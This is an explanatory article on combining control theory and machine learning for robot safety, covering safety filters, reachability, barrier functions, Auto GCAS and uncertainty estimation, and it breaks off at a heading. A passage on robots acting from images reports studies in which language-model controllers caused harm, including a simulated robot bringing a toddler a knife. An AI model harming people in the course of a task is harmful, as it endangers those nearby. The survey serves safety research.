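# Combining control theory and machine learning for robot safety

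## The two halves of robot safety: noticing trouble and choosing a safe action

Robot safety is the study of how to keep robots from doing harm while they work. A robot in a kitchen can spill, crush or topple things as well as collide with them, though engineers have commonly equated safety with avoiding collisions. Control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, offers ways to compute actions that keep a robot safe. Machine learning offers ways to estimate how much to trust a prediction and to recognise situations unlike those in a robot's training data. A growing body of work combines the two fields.

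*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull wooden blocks out of a tower and place them on top without knocking it over. The arm had one camera facing the tower and another on its wrist. Such an arm needs to predict how the tower will respond if the gripper pulls harder or slightly to the left. It also needs some way to tell when that prediction can't be trusted, because most of the ways a tower can fall never appear in the training data. Once a pull starts to go wrong, the arm needs a safe action to take. Stopping is not always enough, because the tower may be left leaning on the gripper.

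### States, models and failures

The two fields grew up with different words for the same things. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review written partly to give them a common vocabulary, describe the problem through a model of how the robot moves, a cost that expresses its task, and constraints that express safety. The model works on states and actions. A state is a list of the quantities that matter for what happens next, such as positions and speeds, and an action is a command to the motors. A dynamics model is the rule that turns one state into the next:

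$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the action, and $w_k$ a random disturbance such as a gust of wind.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a toy car that drives across a flat floor at a constant one metre per second. The car's state has three numbers, two for position and one for heading. Its only actions are to go straight or to turn left or right at 1.25 radians per second. Every twentieth of a second, the model moves the car five centimetres along its heading and updates the heading. A round obstacle with a radius of half a metre stands in the middle of the floor. The failure set, the states the robot must never enter, contains every state whose position is inside that circle, whatever the heading.

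A robot can be outside the failure set and still be unable to avoid entering it. The car's tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres, so if it is heading straight for the obstacle's centre, it must start turning at least 52 centimetres from the edge to avoid a crash. The safe set therefore contains only the states from which some sequence of actions keeps the robot out of the failure set for good.

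The task policy is the rule that chooses actions to complete the task. It is now often a neural network, and its training may not have taught it where the safe set ends. The constraints on it also vary in strictness. Brunke and colleagues distinguish constraints that always hold, those that hold with at least a stated probability, and those that a penalty merely encourages, and people use the word "safe" for all three.

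Nobody can write down a Jenga tower's state as they can the car's three numbers, because it depends on the friction between each pair of blocks and exactly how each block sits, and the cameras show neither. Researchers therefore train a world model, a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe after a given action. It compresses camera images and other readings into an internal code, the latent state, and predicts how that code will change. In the simulations of Nakamura and colleagues, the code had 544 numbers. To define the failure set, people label recorded images as safe or failed instead of writing an inequality, and a classifier learns the boundary among the latent states.

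A learned model can be unsure for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or hidden detail in the world. For example, if a robot pulls the same block from two towers that look identical, one may stand while the other falls because of looseness no camera can see. More recordings of the same kind will not remove this uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the model lacks the knowledge to predict what follows, such as when the tower leans in a way that no recording contains, and more data could remove it.

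Such a tower is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the data on which the model was trained. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note that researchers have no agreed definition of the term. They also note that a model can fail even when the world has not changed, on rare inputs that its finite training set covered thinly. They would rather ask when a particular model is competent.

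### Who does what

Andrea Bajcsy, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, teaches a graduate course on the safety of embodied AI. According to the course page, *Embodied Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2025), control theory "enables the computation of safe decisions", while machine learning "enables uncertainty quantification and anomaly detection". The 2026 *Syllabus* keeps this sentence. In 2025, the course spent January and early February largely on games against a worst-case opponent and on safety filters, which check each proposed action at run time and change it when it would lead to failure. The statistical half began in March with methods for measuring a model's uncertainty and setting alarm thresholds. Bajcsy's slides for the opening lecture, *Embodied AI Safety*, list how to couple anomaly detection with actions that mitigate the anomalies as an open challenge.

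Detecting trouble and choosing a safe action are separate tasks, but they do not divide neatly between machine learning and control theory. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions work best, is a branch of machine learning that computes decisions. Control theory has also long dealt with uncertainty; robust control guarantees stability against every disturbance up to a size fixed in advance. Brunke and colleagues instead distinguish control from reinforcement learning by where each starts. In their account, control traditionally starts from a given model and derives guarantees for known operating conditions, whereas reinforcement learning starts from data and adapts readily to new settings but gives up formal guarantees. Even the Jenga work mixes the two fields, since it uses reinforcement learning to solve a control problem.

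### Why each job needs the other

A runtime monitor watches a robot while it works and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, the alarm goes off on a delivery drone because its obstacle-recognition network cannot handle the objects it has encountered. The drone is in the air and must respond. It can land or continue in a reduced mode, but landing blind on a busy road is also dangerous. The importance of the alarm also depends on what the drone is doing, since missing an unfamiliar bird far away is less likely to cause a collision than missing a nearby tree. Sinha and colleagues conclude that engineers must design the monitor, the decision-making and the fallback strategies together. Seo and colleagues similarly object that detection alone leaves robots "aware" of their uncertainty but unable to "act".

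*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) offers some experimental support for this. It compared several safeguards for language models steering a simulated car between obstacles. One was a monitor that could only stop the run. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation before the crash, which no real car at speed can do. Its runs reached the goal no more often than runs with no monitor. A safeguard whose monitor and fallback policy (which takes over when the task policy is overruled) were trained together had the highest success rate with every language model tried.

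Adding a separately trained recovery policy to the stop-only monitor barely improved success. The monitor had learned only whether the next step would end in a crash, so it tended to raise the alarm when the car could no longer avoid one. A robot with both a detector and a fallback can still fail if the two are poorly matched. However, this test was a simulation with a deliberately short-sighted detector, and stopping may often be a good fallback for a slow arm above a table. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) describes learned models that recognised dangerous states but ranked the available actions barely better than chance.

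The toy car example has the opposite weakness. Its 52 centimetres follow from the dynamics model, the measured position and the failure set, and an error in any of these makes the answer wrong even if the mathematics is correct. If the tyres slip and the car turns at half the expected rate, it needs about 86 centimetres. If the obstacle is 20 centimetres closer than measured, a car that waits until the last moment calculated to be safe will hit it. If the obstacle was left out of the failure set, driving straight through it will be calculated as safe. Deciding what belongs in the failure set can be awkward even on an ordinary road. Bajcsy's slides give the example of a plastic bag, which might be an obstacle or something a car can safely crush.

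Seo and colleagues observe that methods for computing safe actions typically assume a perfect state representation and a faithful model. A learned world model is unlikely to provide either. In one of their demonstrations, the training data never showed the car entering a forbidden region, and the model predicted that a car driving into it would jump to a safe spot elsewhere. A safety calculation that relies on such a model will classify the move as safe. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their own method can guarantee only that the robot does all it can to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

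Control theorists have long handled uncertainty by assuming the worst case within some bound and planning for it. This approach is sound, but someone has to supply the bound. If it is too small, real conditions can fall outside it and the guarantee may not hold. A bound that is too large makes the robot refuse safe actions, a tendency known as conservatism.

So the case for joining the two rests on a pair of claims that experiments can test:

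- A detector joined to a computed fallback prevents failures that the detector alone would only have announced.
- A safety calculation that takes account of its model's uncertainty prevents failures that the same calculation lets through when it trusts the model completely.

A fair test runs the same robot on the same task with and without the added half. It must count finished tasks as well as safety failures, since a robot can avoid safety failures by never moving. Even if both claims hold, Seo and colleagues concede that a prediction can be wrong in situations the detector classifies as familiar, and the robot then gets no alarm to act on.

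### Robots that act from images

These questions have become pressing because of how people now build robots. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands, with no hand-written description of the scene in between. Xiaomi (2026) pre-trained one on 100,000 hours of recorded manipulation from more than 1,700 kinds of setting. Other groups use general-purpose models that were not built for robots. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used one to direct a humanoid's ready-made skills to tidy a kitchen it had not seen before.

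Nobody can write down the dynamics of everything in that kitchen, or list every way a robot could make a mess there. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of an arm lifting an open bag of sweets. A camera can easily detect sweets on the table, but by then it is too late to prevent the spill. If the arm has yanked the bottom of the bag upwards, the sweets will come out however gently it moves afterwards, and no engineer has an equation for when the spill becomes unavoidable.

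Meanwhile, the policies often complete tasks without doing so safely. In Bolla's tests on simulated household tasks, a vision-language-action model completed 88.0% of its episodes, but only 70.5% were free of violations such as knocking a bystanding object more than five millimetres or pressing with over 200 newtons. Huang (2026), in *LEASH*, tested six frontier models as robot controllers and reports generally high rates of harm. A model that behaves well in conversation may still act unsafely when it controls a robot. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found that Claude models almost always behaved well in written scenarios, yet one of them, steering a simulated robot, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the figure does not estimate everyday risk. They conclude that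 the models often failed to understand their surroundings, which is the kind of ignorance an uncertainty estimate ought to expose.

### The same pairing for chatbots

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) applies the pairing to generative AI, where the action is a sentence and the state is the model's internal representation of the conversation. In its example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot says to take a bowl, the child may choose a metal one and put it in the microwave, so a safety filter would change the reply in advance to ask for a microwave-safe bowl. The failure set contains situations that violate a person's critical needs, such as injury or financial ruin, and the filter plans for the worst human response its assumptions allow. Bajcsy and Fisac want generative AI to supply the broad knowledge of people and context that control theory lacks, and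 control theory to supply the foresight. They write that detecting an unsafe input "alone is not enough". They prove that a conversation under such a filter never enters the failure set, provided that it starts in a safe state, the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback would work, and people behave within the assumed limits. The proof covers failures as the AI infers them, which may not match what happens to the child. Bajcsy and Fisac also expect learned components to allow only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, so rare disasters would remain possible. Their evidence in 2024 was a few prompts in which GPT-4 identified household hazards. Pandya and colleagues, who include Bajcsy and Fisac, later applied the idea in their simulated driving experiments.

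## How control theory computes a safe action

Suppose a cart is 1.5 metres from a wall and rolling towards it at 2 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by at most 2 metres per second each second. The failure set contains every state in which the cart touches the wall, so the cart is currently outside it. A cart moving at the same speed 10 centimetres from the wall is also outside the failure set, but it will crash even if it brakes as hard as it can.

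Stopping from speed $v$ with braking $a$ takes a distance of $v^2/(2a)$, which comes to 1 metre for this cart. If $d$ is the distance to the wall, the safety value is the gap that remains once the cart has stopped:

$V = d - \frac{v^2}{2a} = 1.5 - 1 = 0.5$ metres

A cart with a positive value can stop with that much room to spare. A negative value means that a crash is unavoidable, even if it is still a second away. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial for engineers, derives the same boundary for a car and a wall and treats it as a speed limit, the highest speed from which the car can still stop at each distance. For the cart at 1.5 metres, that speed is about 2.4 metres per second.

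*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines a set of states as safe if it does not overlap the failure set and some policy can keep the robot inside it forever. Even a small set can meet this definition, such as the states in which the cart stands still in front of the wall, but a robot confined to those states would never move. The full safe set is the largest set that meets the definition. For the cart, it contains every state with a value of zero or more.

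### A filter that switches

The simplest safety filter uses the value to decide whether to allow a proposed action. Suppose the cart's task policy makes a decision every 0.2 seconds and always proposes to hold the current speed. The filter predicts the state 0.2 seconds later and computes its value. If the value is zero or more, the filter allows the proposal. Otherwise, it applies the fallback policy, full braking, for that step.

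| Decision | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Value after holding speed (m) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.0 | 0.10 | allowed |
| 2 | 1.10 | 2.0 | −0.30 | full braking |
| 3 | 0.74 | 1.6 | −0.22 | full braking |
| 4 | 0.46 | 1.2 | −0.14 | full braking |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.8 | −0.06 | full braking |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.4 | 0.02 | allowed |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.4 | −0.06 | full braking |

The cart stops two centimetres from the wall without ever braking earlier than necessary, but the ride is rough. The brakes go from nothing to full, release for one step, then return to full. Engineers call this chatter, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it can wear out motors and alarm passengers. One remedy is a latch, which keeps the fallback active until some release condition holds. If the filter held the brakes on from the second decision until the cart stopped, the cart would stop ten centimetres from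 the wall.

### The best action against the worst disturbance

The cart's value came from a formula for braking distance. Most robots have no such formula, but Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a general procedure that computes the value without one. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the computation as a game in which one player picks the robot's actions to keep it out of the failure set, and an opponent picks disturbances to push it in. The opponent sees the robot's action before choosing. Real disturbances such as wind don't respond to the robot's action in this way, but giving the opponent this advantage ensures that the guarantee covers the worst possible disturbance for any action the robot takes.

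The mathematician Rufus Isaacs, who developed the theory of such games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s, showed how to make them easier to solve. Whether the robot crashes is a yes-or-no question, and a bare no gives little hint of how to play better. Isaacs replaced it with a question of degree: how close does the robot come to crashing? The best strategies for that game are also the best for the original one. In discrete time, the solution satisfies a recursion:

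$V_k(x) = \min\{\, g(x),\ \max_u \min_w V_{k+1}(f(x,u,w)) \,\}$

The margin $g(x)$ is the distance from the current state to the failure set, and it is negative inside that set. The dynamics model $f$ gives the next state for action $u$ and disturbance $w$, and the nested maximum and minimum select the best action against the worst disturbance. The outer minimum takes the smallest margin over time. If the robot is ten centimetres from failure now, the computed value cannot exceed ten centimetres, even if the robot later moves further away.

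The calculation starts at a final time, where the value equals the margin, and works backwards. Hsu and colleagues note that the values typically stop changing after finitely many steps, and they then hold for all future time. The calculation also gives the fallback policy, which in each state takes the action that achieves the maximum.

On a dusty floor, the cart may lose up to 0.4 metres per second squared of braking. The worst case leaves 1.6, so stopping takes 1.25 metres and the value falls from 0.5 to 0.25. One more step at full speed would bring the value to −0.15, so the filter brakes at the first decision instead of the second. A generous bound makes the filter conservative, because the cart brakes early even if the floor turns out to be clean.

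In continuous time the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. Its central term is the Hamiltonian:

$\max_u \min_w \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x,u,w)$

In this formula, $f$ is the state's rate of change, and $\nabla V$ is how much the value changes with a small change in each part of the state. Their product is the rate at which the value rises or falls. For the cart on a clean floor with braking $b$, that rate is $-v + vb/a$. Full braking ($b = a$) makes the rate zero, so the cart keeps its margin. If the cart holds its speed at 2 metres per second, the value falls by 2 metres per second, or 0.4 metres over the first step in the table.

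### Discounting, so that a program can learn the value

Reinforcement learning solves this kind of equation by starting from a guess and correcting it repeatedly. With no final time to start from, the recursion above is unsuitable, because wrong answers can satisfy it. Suppose a network's guess is −10 for every state. The best next value is then −10, the smaller of that and the margin is −10, and the guess passes the test although the cart may be a kilometre from any wall. The discounted safety Bellman equation removes the problem. Without the disturbance, it reads:

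$V(x) = (1-\lambda)\, g(x) + \lambda \min\{\, g(x),\ \max_u V(f(x,u)) \,\}$

The discount factor $\lambda$ is slightly below 1. The second term is the old recursion, and the first mixes in a little of the present margin, which the robot can measure without predicting anything. A constant guess of −10 no longer satisfies the recursion wherever the margin differs from −10. Each round of correction multiplies the largest error by at most $\lambda$, so the guesses converge on a single answer. One can read $1-\lambda$ as the chance that the episode ends at this step, with the present margin as the final score.

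Discounting gives distant crashes less weight, which can make an unsafe state look safe. For example, a cart moving at 2 metres per second, 0.9 metres from a wall, cannot stop in time, and its true value is −0.1. With 0.2-second steps and $\lambda = 0.9$, the discounted equation gives +0.10, which a filter would classify as safe. With $\lambda = 0.99$ it gives −0.08, which at least has the right sign. Training therefore has to end with a discount factor close to 1.

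### From grids to networks

The traditional way to solve the undiscounted recursion is to store a value for every point on a grid of states. With 100 grid points for each quantity, the cart's two quantities need 10,000 entries, and the three quantities of the toy car in Nakamura and colleagues' simulations need a million. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six quantities, which need a trillion entries. A robot arm with seven joints has fourteen quantities, an angle and a speed for each joint, and would need $10^{28}$ entries. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split some systems into smaller pieces and solve those separately, but this works only if the dynamics have a suitable structure.

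A neural network can replace the grid. It takes a state as input and outputs an estimated value, and is trained until its outputs roughly satisfy the equation. If engineers have an explicit dynamics model, they can sample states anywhere and penalise the network wherever the two sides of the equation disagree. Reinforcement learning needs only a simulator, or the robot itself, to produce sequences of states and actions. Some researchers have trained such networks on a signal that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Hsu and colleagues report that this is slow because the network gets no useful signal until a failure occurs, whereas a margin in metres also lets it learn from near misses. Engineers can also train a separate network to choose the disturbance, acting as the robot's opponent. A four-legged robot used a policy from that kind of training as a safety filter to stay on its feet when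 a person kicked it.

Replacing the grid calculation with a neural network loses the proof of safety. The grid calculation is correct up to numerical error, but a network may be wrong by any amount in states that its training rarely visited. An error of 0.3 metres in the wrong direction would be enough to let the cart through at its second decision. Hsu and colleagues state that filters built on learned values come with no guarantees. Statistical theory can supply a probabilistic guarantee if the robot works in environments drawn from the same distribution as its training environments, but that guarantee does not cover a robot that enters a different kind of environment.

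### Correcting an action gradually

A control barrier function (CBF) offers a way to avoid the switching filter's all-or-nothing braking. It is a smooth function $h$ of the state, positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge. In every state of the set, some available action must satisfy the condition

$\dot{h}(x,u) \geq -\gamma\, h(x)$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes under action $u$. The right side limits how fast $h$ may fall, in proportion to its current value. The robot may therefore reduce $h$ quickly when far from the edge, but not at all at the edge, where $h$ is zero. The constant $\gamma$ sets how fast the robot may approach the edge, and the general theory allows other increasing functions of $h$ in place of $\gamma h$.

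The cart's safety value can serve as $h$. At 2 metres per second, with braking $b$, it changes at the rate $-2 + b$. The value is 0.5, so the condition becomes

$-2 + b \geq -0.5\,\gamma$, that is, $b \geq 2 - 0.5\,\gamma$

With $\gamma = 1$ per second, the cart must brake at 1.5 metres per second squared or more. If the task policy proposes no braking, the filter applies exactly 1.5, because it picks the permitted action closest to the proposal. On many robots the motor commands enter the dynamics linearly, so finding the closest permitted action is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second.

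The resulting ride differs from the one in the table. Braking stays near 1.5 for most of a second, then eases off as the cart slows, and the cart creeps over the last few centimetres. The filter also intervenes much earlier. With $\gamma = 1$, a cart at 2 metres per second must start braking 3 metres from the wall, whereas the switching filter let it hold its speed until 1.1 metres. Raising $\gamma$ to 4 lets the cart coast at 1.5 metres, as the switching filter did. But in Hsu and colleagues' proof for a filter with fixed decision times, $\gamma$ must stay below one divided by the time between decisions, so the limit for the cart is 5. A larger value would let the cart use up more margin in one step than it has.

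Finding a valid $h$ is the hard part. Distance to the wall fails because its rate of change is $-v$, and no brake can change the speed instantly, so a fast cart near the wall would have no action that met the condition. Hsu and colleagues report that methods for constructing barrier functions tend to scale poorly and work only for restricted classes of system. A smooth safety value is itself a valid barrier function, so one option is to compute the value first and use the barrier condition only to soften the intervention, but this brings back the problem of computing the value.

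### Checking an escape before each step

Backup filters need only a fallback policy and a small set of states in which the robot can safely remain, such as standing still, rather than a description of the whole safe set. Before each step, the filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback, and checks that the simulated path stays out of the failure set and ends in the small set. For the cart, it simulates 0.2 seconds at full speed and then hard braking. The simulated cart stops 0.1 metres short of the wall, so the filter allows the step. At the next decision, the same simulation ends in a crash, so the filter makes the cart brake. The cart can still stop in time because the previous check showed that braking from this state would work.

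A predictive filter replaces the fixed fallback with a plan that it recalculates at every step. It searches for a sequence of actions that keeps the robot out of the failure set and brings it to the small set, with a first action as close as possible to the task policy's proposal. To allow for disturbances, it enlarges the failure set and shrinks the small set by as much as the robot could stray from its plan. A recalculated plan can permit more actions than a fixed emergency manoeuvre, but the filter must solve an optimisation problem before each action.

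*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs that start from the same fallback policy. Model predictive shielding runs the check just described, always with the switch to the fallback one step ahead. A filter called gatekeeper tries many switching times and leaves the task policy in control until the latest one it finds that passes. Backup CBF gradually adjusts the action to keep the robot within the set of states from which an immediate switch to the fallback would succeed.

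These designs can fail because they check whether the fallback is safe instead of whether the planned route is. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with a recess in one wall. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed, and the robot's fallback policy was to hide in the recess. Once the robot was some way along the hallway, the obstacle would hit it if it turned back, but it could safely continue to the goal. Model predictive shielding and Backup CBF kept retreating to the recess and never reached the goal. Gatekeeper hid for one pass and then continued to the goal. In a second simulation, a car on a motorway had a clear lane ahead, and its fallback was to change lanes. The car finished the drive with all three filters, but only gatekeeper never overrode the car's own controller.

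| Filter in Kim and colleagues' simulations | Steps left to the task policy, hallway | Reached the goal, hallway | Steps left to the task policy, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

Part of this result is a theorem that gatekeeper accepts the task policy's action in any state where model predictive shielding does, because one step ahead is among the switching times that gatekeeper tries. The corresponding result for Backup CBF covers only the interior of the region where that filter stays inactive. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the percentages average five runs per scenario, the scenarios suit gatekeeper's strengths, and one of the paper's authors helped to invent gatekeeper. Looking further ahead also requires the forecast to stay accurate for longer.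 In the hallway, gatekeeper searched up to 10 seconds of task driving followed by 12 seconds of fallback, which is reasonable for an obstacle that repeats the same motion but much less so for people. Kim and colleagues add that a poor fallback policy or an inaccurate model would hurt all three designs.

### The perfect filter and its assumptions

In principle, a filter need not cost the robot any performance at all. Hsu and colleagues state this as a proposition. Consider a filter that knows the exact safe set. It passes every action that keeps the robot in the set under all allowed disturbances, and replaces every other action with one that does. Then the best task policy that ignores safety, acting through the filter, performs as well as the best policy that obeys the safety constraint by itself:

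$\min_{\pi\ \text{safe}} J(\pi) = \min_{\pi} J(\phi \circ \pi)$

Here $J$ measures how badly a policy does the task, $\phi$ is the filter, and $\phi \circ \pi$ is policy $\pi$ with the filter applied to its actions. The filter never changes the actions of a policy that is already safe, so filtering cannot make the best safe policy worse. Every filtered policy is safe, so none of them can beat the best safe policy. One team can therefore build the filter without knowing the task, while another trains the task policy without worrying about safety.

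Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute such a filter for most robots of practical interest. Real filters use smaller safe sets, and the hallway example shows how much this can reduce performance. The separation concerns the best policy for the filtered robot, whereas a policy trained without the filter may keep steering into the edge of the safe set, where constant overrides interfere with its task. Some researchers found that adding the safety value to the reward during training made the filter intervene less often.

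A weaker theorem in the same review applies to filters that people can build. It requires a monitor that approves an action only if the fallback policy could keep the robot safe afterwards. The filter must also block unapproved actions whenever the fallback would pass the monitor's check. If the robot starts in a state that passes the check, it never enters the failure set, whatever the task policy does. The robot does not have to use the fallback, as long as the fallback always remains available. Switching filters, barrier functions and backup filters are all special cases. Bajcsy and Fisac's proof about filtered conversations has the same structure, with conditions on the starting state and the monitor.

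These guarantees all assume that the state is known, the model error is bounded and the failure set is complete. If any of these assumptions is false, the toy car's 52 centimetres could be wrong. Engineers can loosen the first assumption by planning for a range of possible states and the second by learning error bounds from data, but both methods add assumptions of their own. Filters on latent states run the same calculations on a learned representation, where all three assumptions are harder to check.

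A probabilistic guarantee allows occasional failures even when all the assumptions hold. Hsu and colleagues think this is acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but troubling for a car, because a car could fail every time in some rare situation and still look safe on average.

### A filter in service: Auto GCAS

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

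Auto GCAS is a backup filter in which the human pilot is the task policy. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over. On the F-16 the fallback is always the same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. Using one manoeuvre lets engineers test it thoroughly, and pilots recognise it from their training. The filter latches, so the manoeuvre continues until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

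Its designers ranked its goals in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and one told researchers that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study of what counts as interference, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Engineers used the results to limit how conservative the system could be. A recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying.

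Pilots flying sound aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). Auto GCAS has a good record of preventing these crashes. In tests that ended in 2010, it made 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and the laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from these crashes. Both organisations helped to develop the system. The US Navy plans to install it on two more types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

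Counting rescues takes some judgement. The F-22 carries a simpler version of the system, with a fixed minimum altitude that the pilot sets. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits this version with three saves, while Lockheed Martin accepts one. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded an alert, and the pilot, who had lost his bearings, recovered the aircraft himself.

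Auto GCAS also works under unusually favorable conditions. Engineers know well how an F-16 flies, the ground doesn't move, and everyone agrees that hitting it is a failure. *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* explains that the system depends on GPS for its position and on a stored database for the terrain. If a supporting subsystem fails, Auto GCAS does not attempt a recovery, because a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. Its failure set does not include other aircraft. A related system for avoiding mid-air collisions passed its flight tests in 2017, but at the time of that report it still lacked a suitable data link to tell each aircraft where the others were.

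### A filter around a vision-language-action model

When a robot arm works from camera images, the filter must find the obstacles itself. It must also identify the object the arm is meant to approach, because an arm that avoids everything cannot pick anything up. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify the intended object from the task policy itself, a vision-language-action model called π0.5. Such models contain many attention heads, components that weight different parts of the input. One head in π0.5 reliably concentrates on the object that the arm is about to approach. The filter exempts that object and treats every other object as an obstacle.

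The method encloses the gripper and each object in an ellipsoid, updates the objects' positions from the camera at every step, and applies a barrier condition to each gap between the gripper and an obstacle. A quadratic program then finds the permitted movement closest to the one π0.5 outputs. The process takes 49 milliseconds per step, just under the 50-millisecond limit set by the robot's control rate.

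Park and colleagues tested the filter only in simulation, on four groups of household tasks. When obstacles moved, the unfiltered model hit something in 76% of episodes on average. A filter that received the obstacle's true position at the start but never updated it reduced this only to 71%. The new filter reduced it to 27% and raised the share of episodes that finished the task without a collision from 21% to 56%. When obstacles were stationary, the new filter cut collisions from 82% to 27%, while the filter given the true position at the start cut them to 21%.

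The filter helps a great deal, but the arm still collides in about a quarter of episodes, largely because the method's guarantees depend on assumptions that don't fully hold here. The filter protects only the gripper, so the elbow can hit things that the gripper avoids. The camera's estimates of shape and position contain errors, and the filter does not model the separate controller that turns gripper movements into joint movements. Park and colleagues also simplified the barrier function, and they describe the result as a practical margin, not a formal certificate. When the quadratic program has no solution, the arm makes an emergency stop, which offers little protection from an obstacle that keeps moving toward it.

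## How a learned model estimates its own uncertainty

The safety calculation for the cart on a dusty floor assumed that the cart could lose at most 0.4 metres per second squared of braking. Gaussian processes, ensembles and conformal prediction can estimate such limits from data, but they need different inputs and fail in different ways.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process takes noisy measurements of an unknown function and returns, for any new input, a predicted value and an error bar. Suppose the function is the amount by which the cart's braking differs from its model at each point along the floor. Before measuring anything, engineers must choose how large the difference typically is and how quickly it changes from place to place. Both choices go into a formula called the kernel. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive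 control*, review the method and name this kernel as the customary one:

$k(z,z') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(z-z')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$

Here $s$ is the typical size of the difference, and the length scale $\ell$ sets how far apart two points can be and still resemble each other. With many measurements, the prediction requires some matrix algebra. With a single exact measurement $y$ at distance $d$, it reduces to

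$\mu = r\,y, \qquad \sigma = s\sqrt{1-r^2}, \qquad r = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$

Suppose $s = 0.4$, the length scale is one metre, and the cart brakes 0.3 more weakly than its model at one spot. Half a metre away, the prediction is 0.26 weaker, with an error bar of 0.19. Two metres away, it is 0.04 weaker, with an error bar of 0.40, which is almost exactly what the engineers assumed before they measured anything. The method is attractive for safety because its error bars widen away from the data.

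How much the error bar widens depends on the kernel. With a length scale of three metres, the same measurement gives an error bar of 0.24 at two metres instead of 0.40. If an oil patch lies between the two points, the smaller error bar is far too narrow. Engineers usually fit the length scale by finding the value that makes the measurements most probable, but Scampicchio and colleagues warn that this search can return a poor value. According to *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026), the usual practice is to hold the fitted values fixed after that. The formula for $\sigma$ does not contain $y$, so from then on the error bar depends on where the measurements were taken but not on their values, and it does not widen when a cart brakes far worse than predicted.

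A safety filter also needs a bound that holds at every point at once, of the form $|g(z)-\mu(z)| \leq \beta\,\sigma(z)$, where $g$ is the true function. The multiplier $\beta$ depends on quantities that are usually unknown, such as a limit on how sharply $g$ can vary, and engineers tend to choose $\beta$ by rule of thumb, which can invalidate the guarantee. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) examines algorithms that tune a controller by trying only settings they have classified as safe. In its numerical experiments, an invalid limit on how sharply the function can vary led to significant safety violations. In a simulation in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026), a safe controller's success rate depended on which published bound it used.

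The other obstacle is the amount of computation. The matrix has a row and a column for every measurement, and the work grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times the data takes a thousand times the computation. Approximations can help. *DADEE* (Ataei and Dhiman, 2024) fitted a one-dimensional curve with a sparse version of the method that matched the full version's accuracy using about a hundredth of the memory. But a camera image is a much larger input than a position on a floor, and world models generally use neural networks instead.

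### Ensembles

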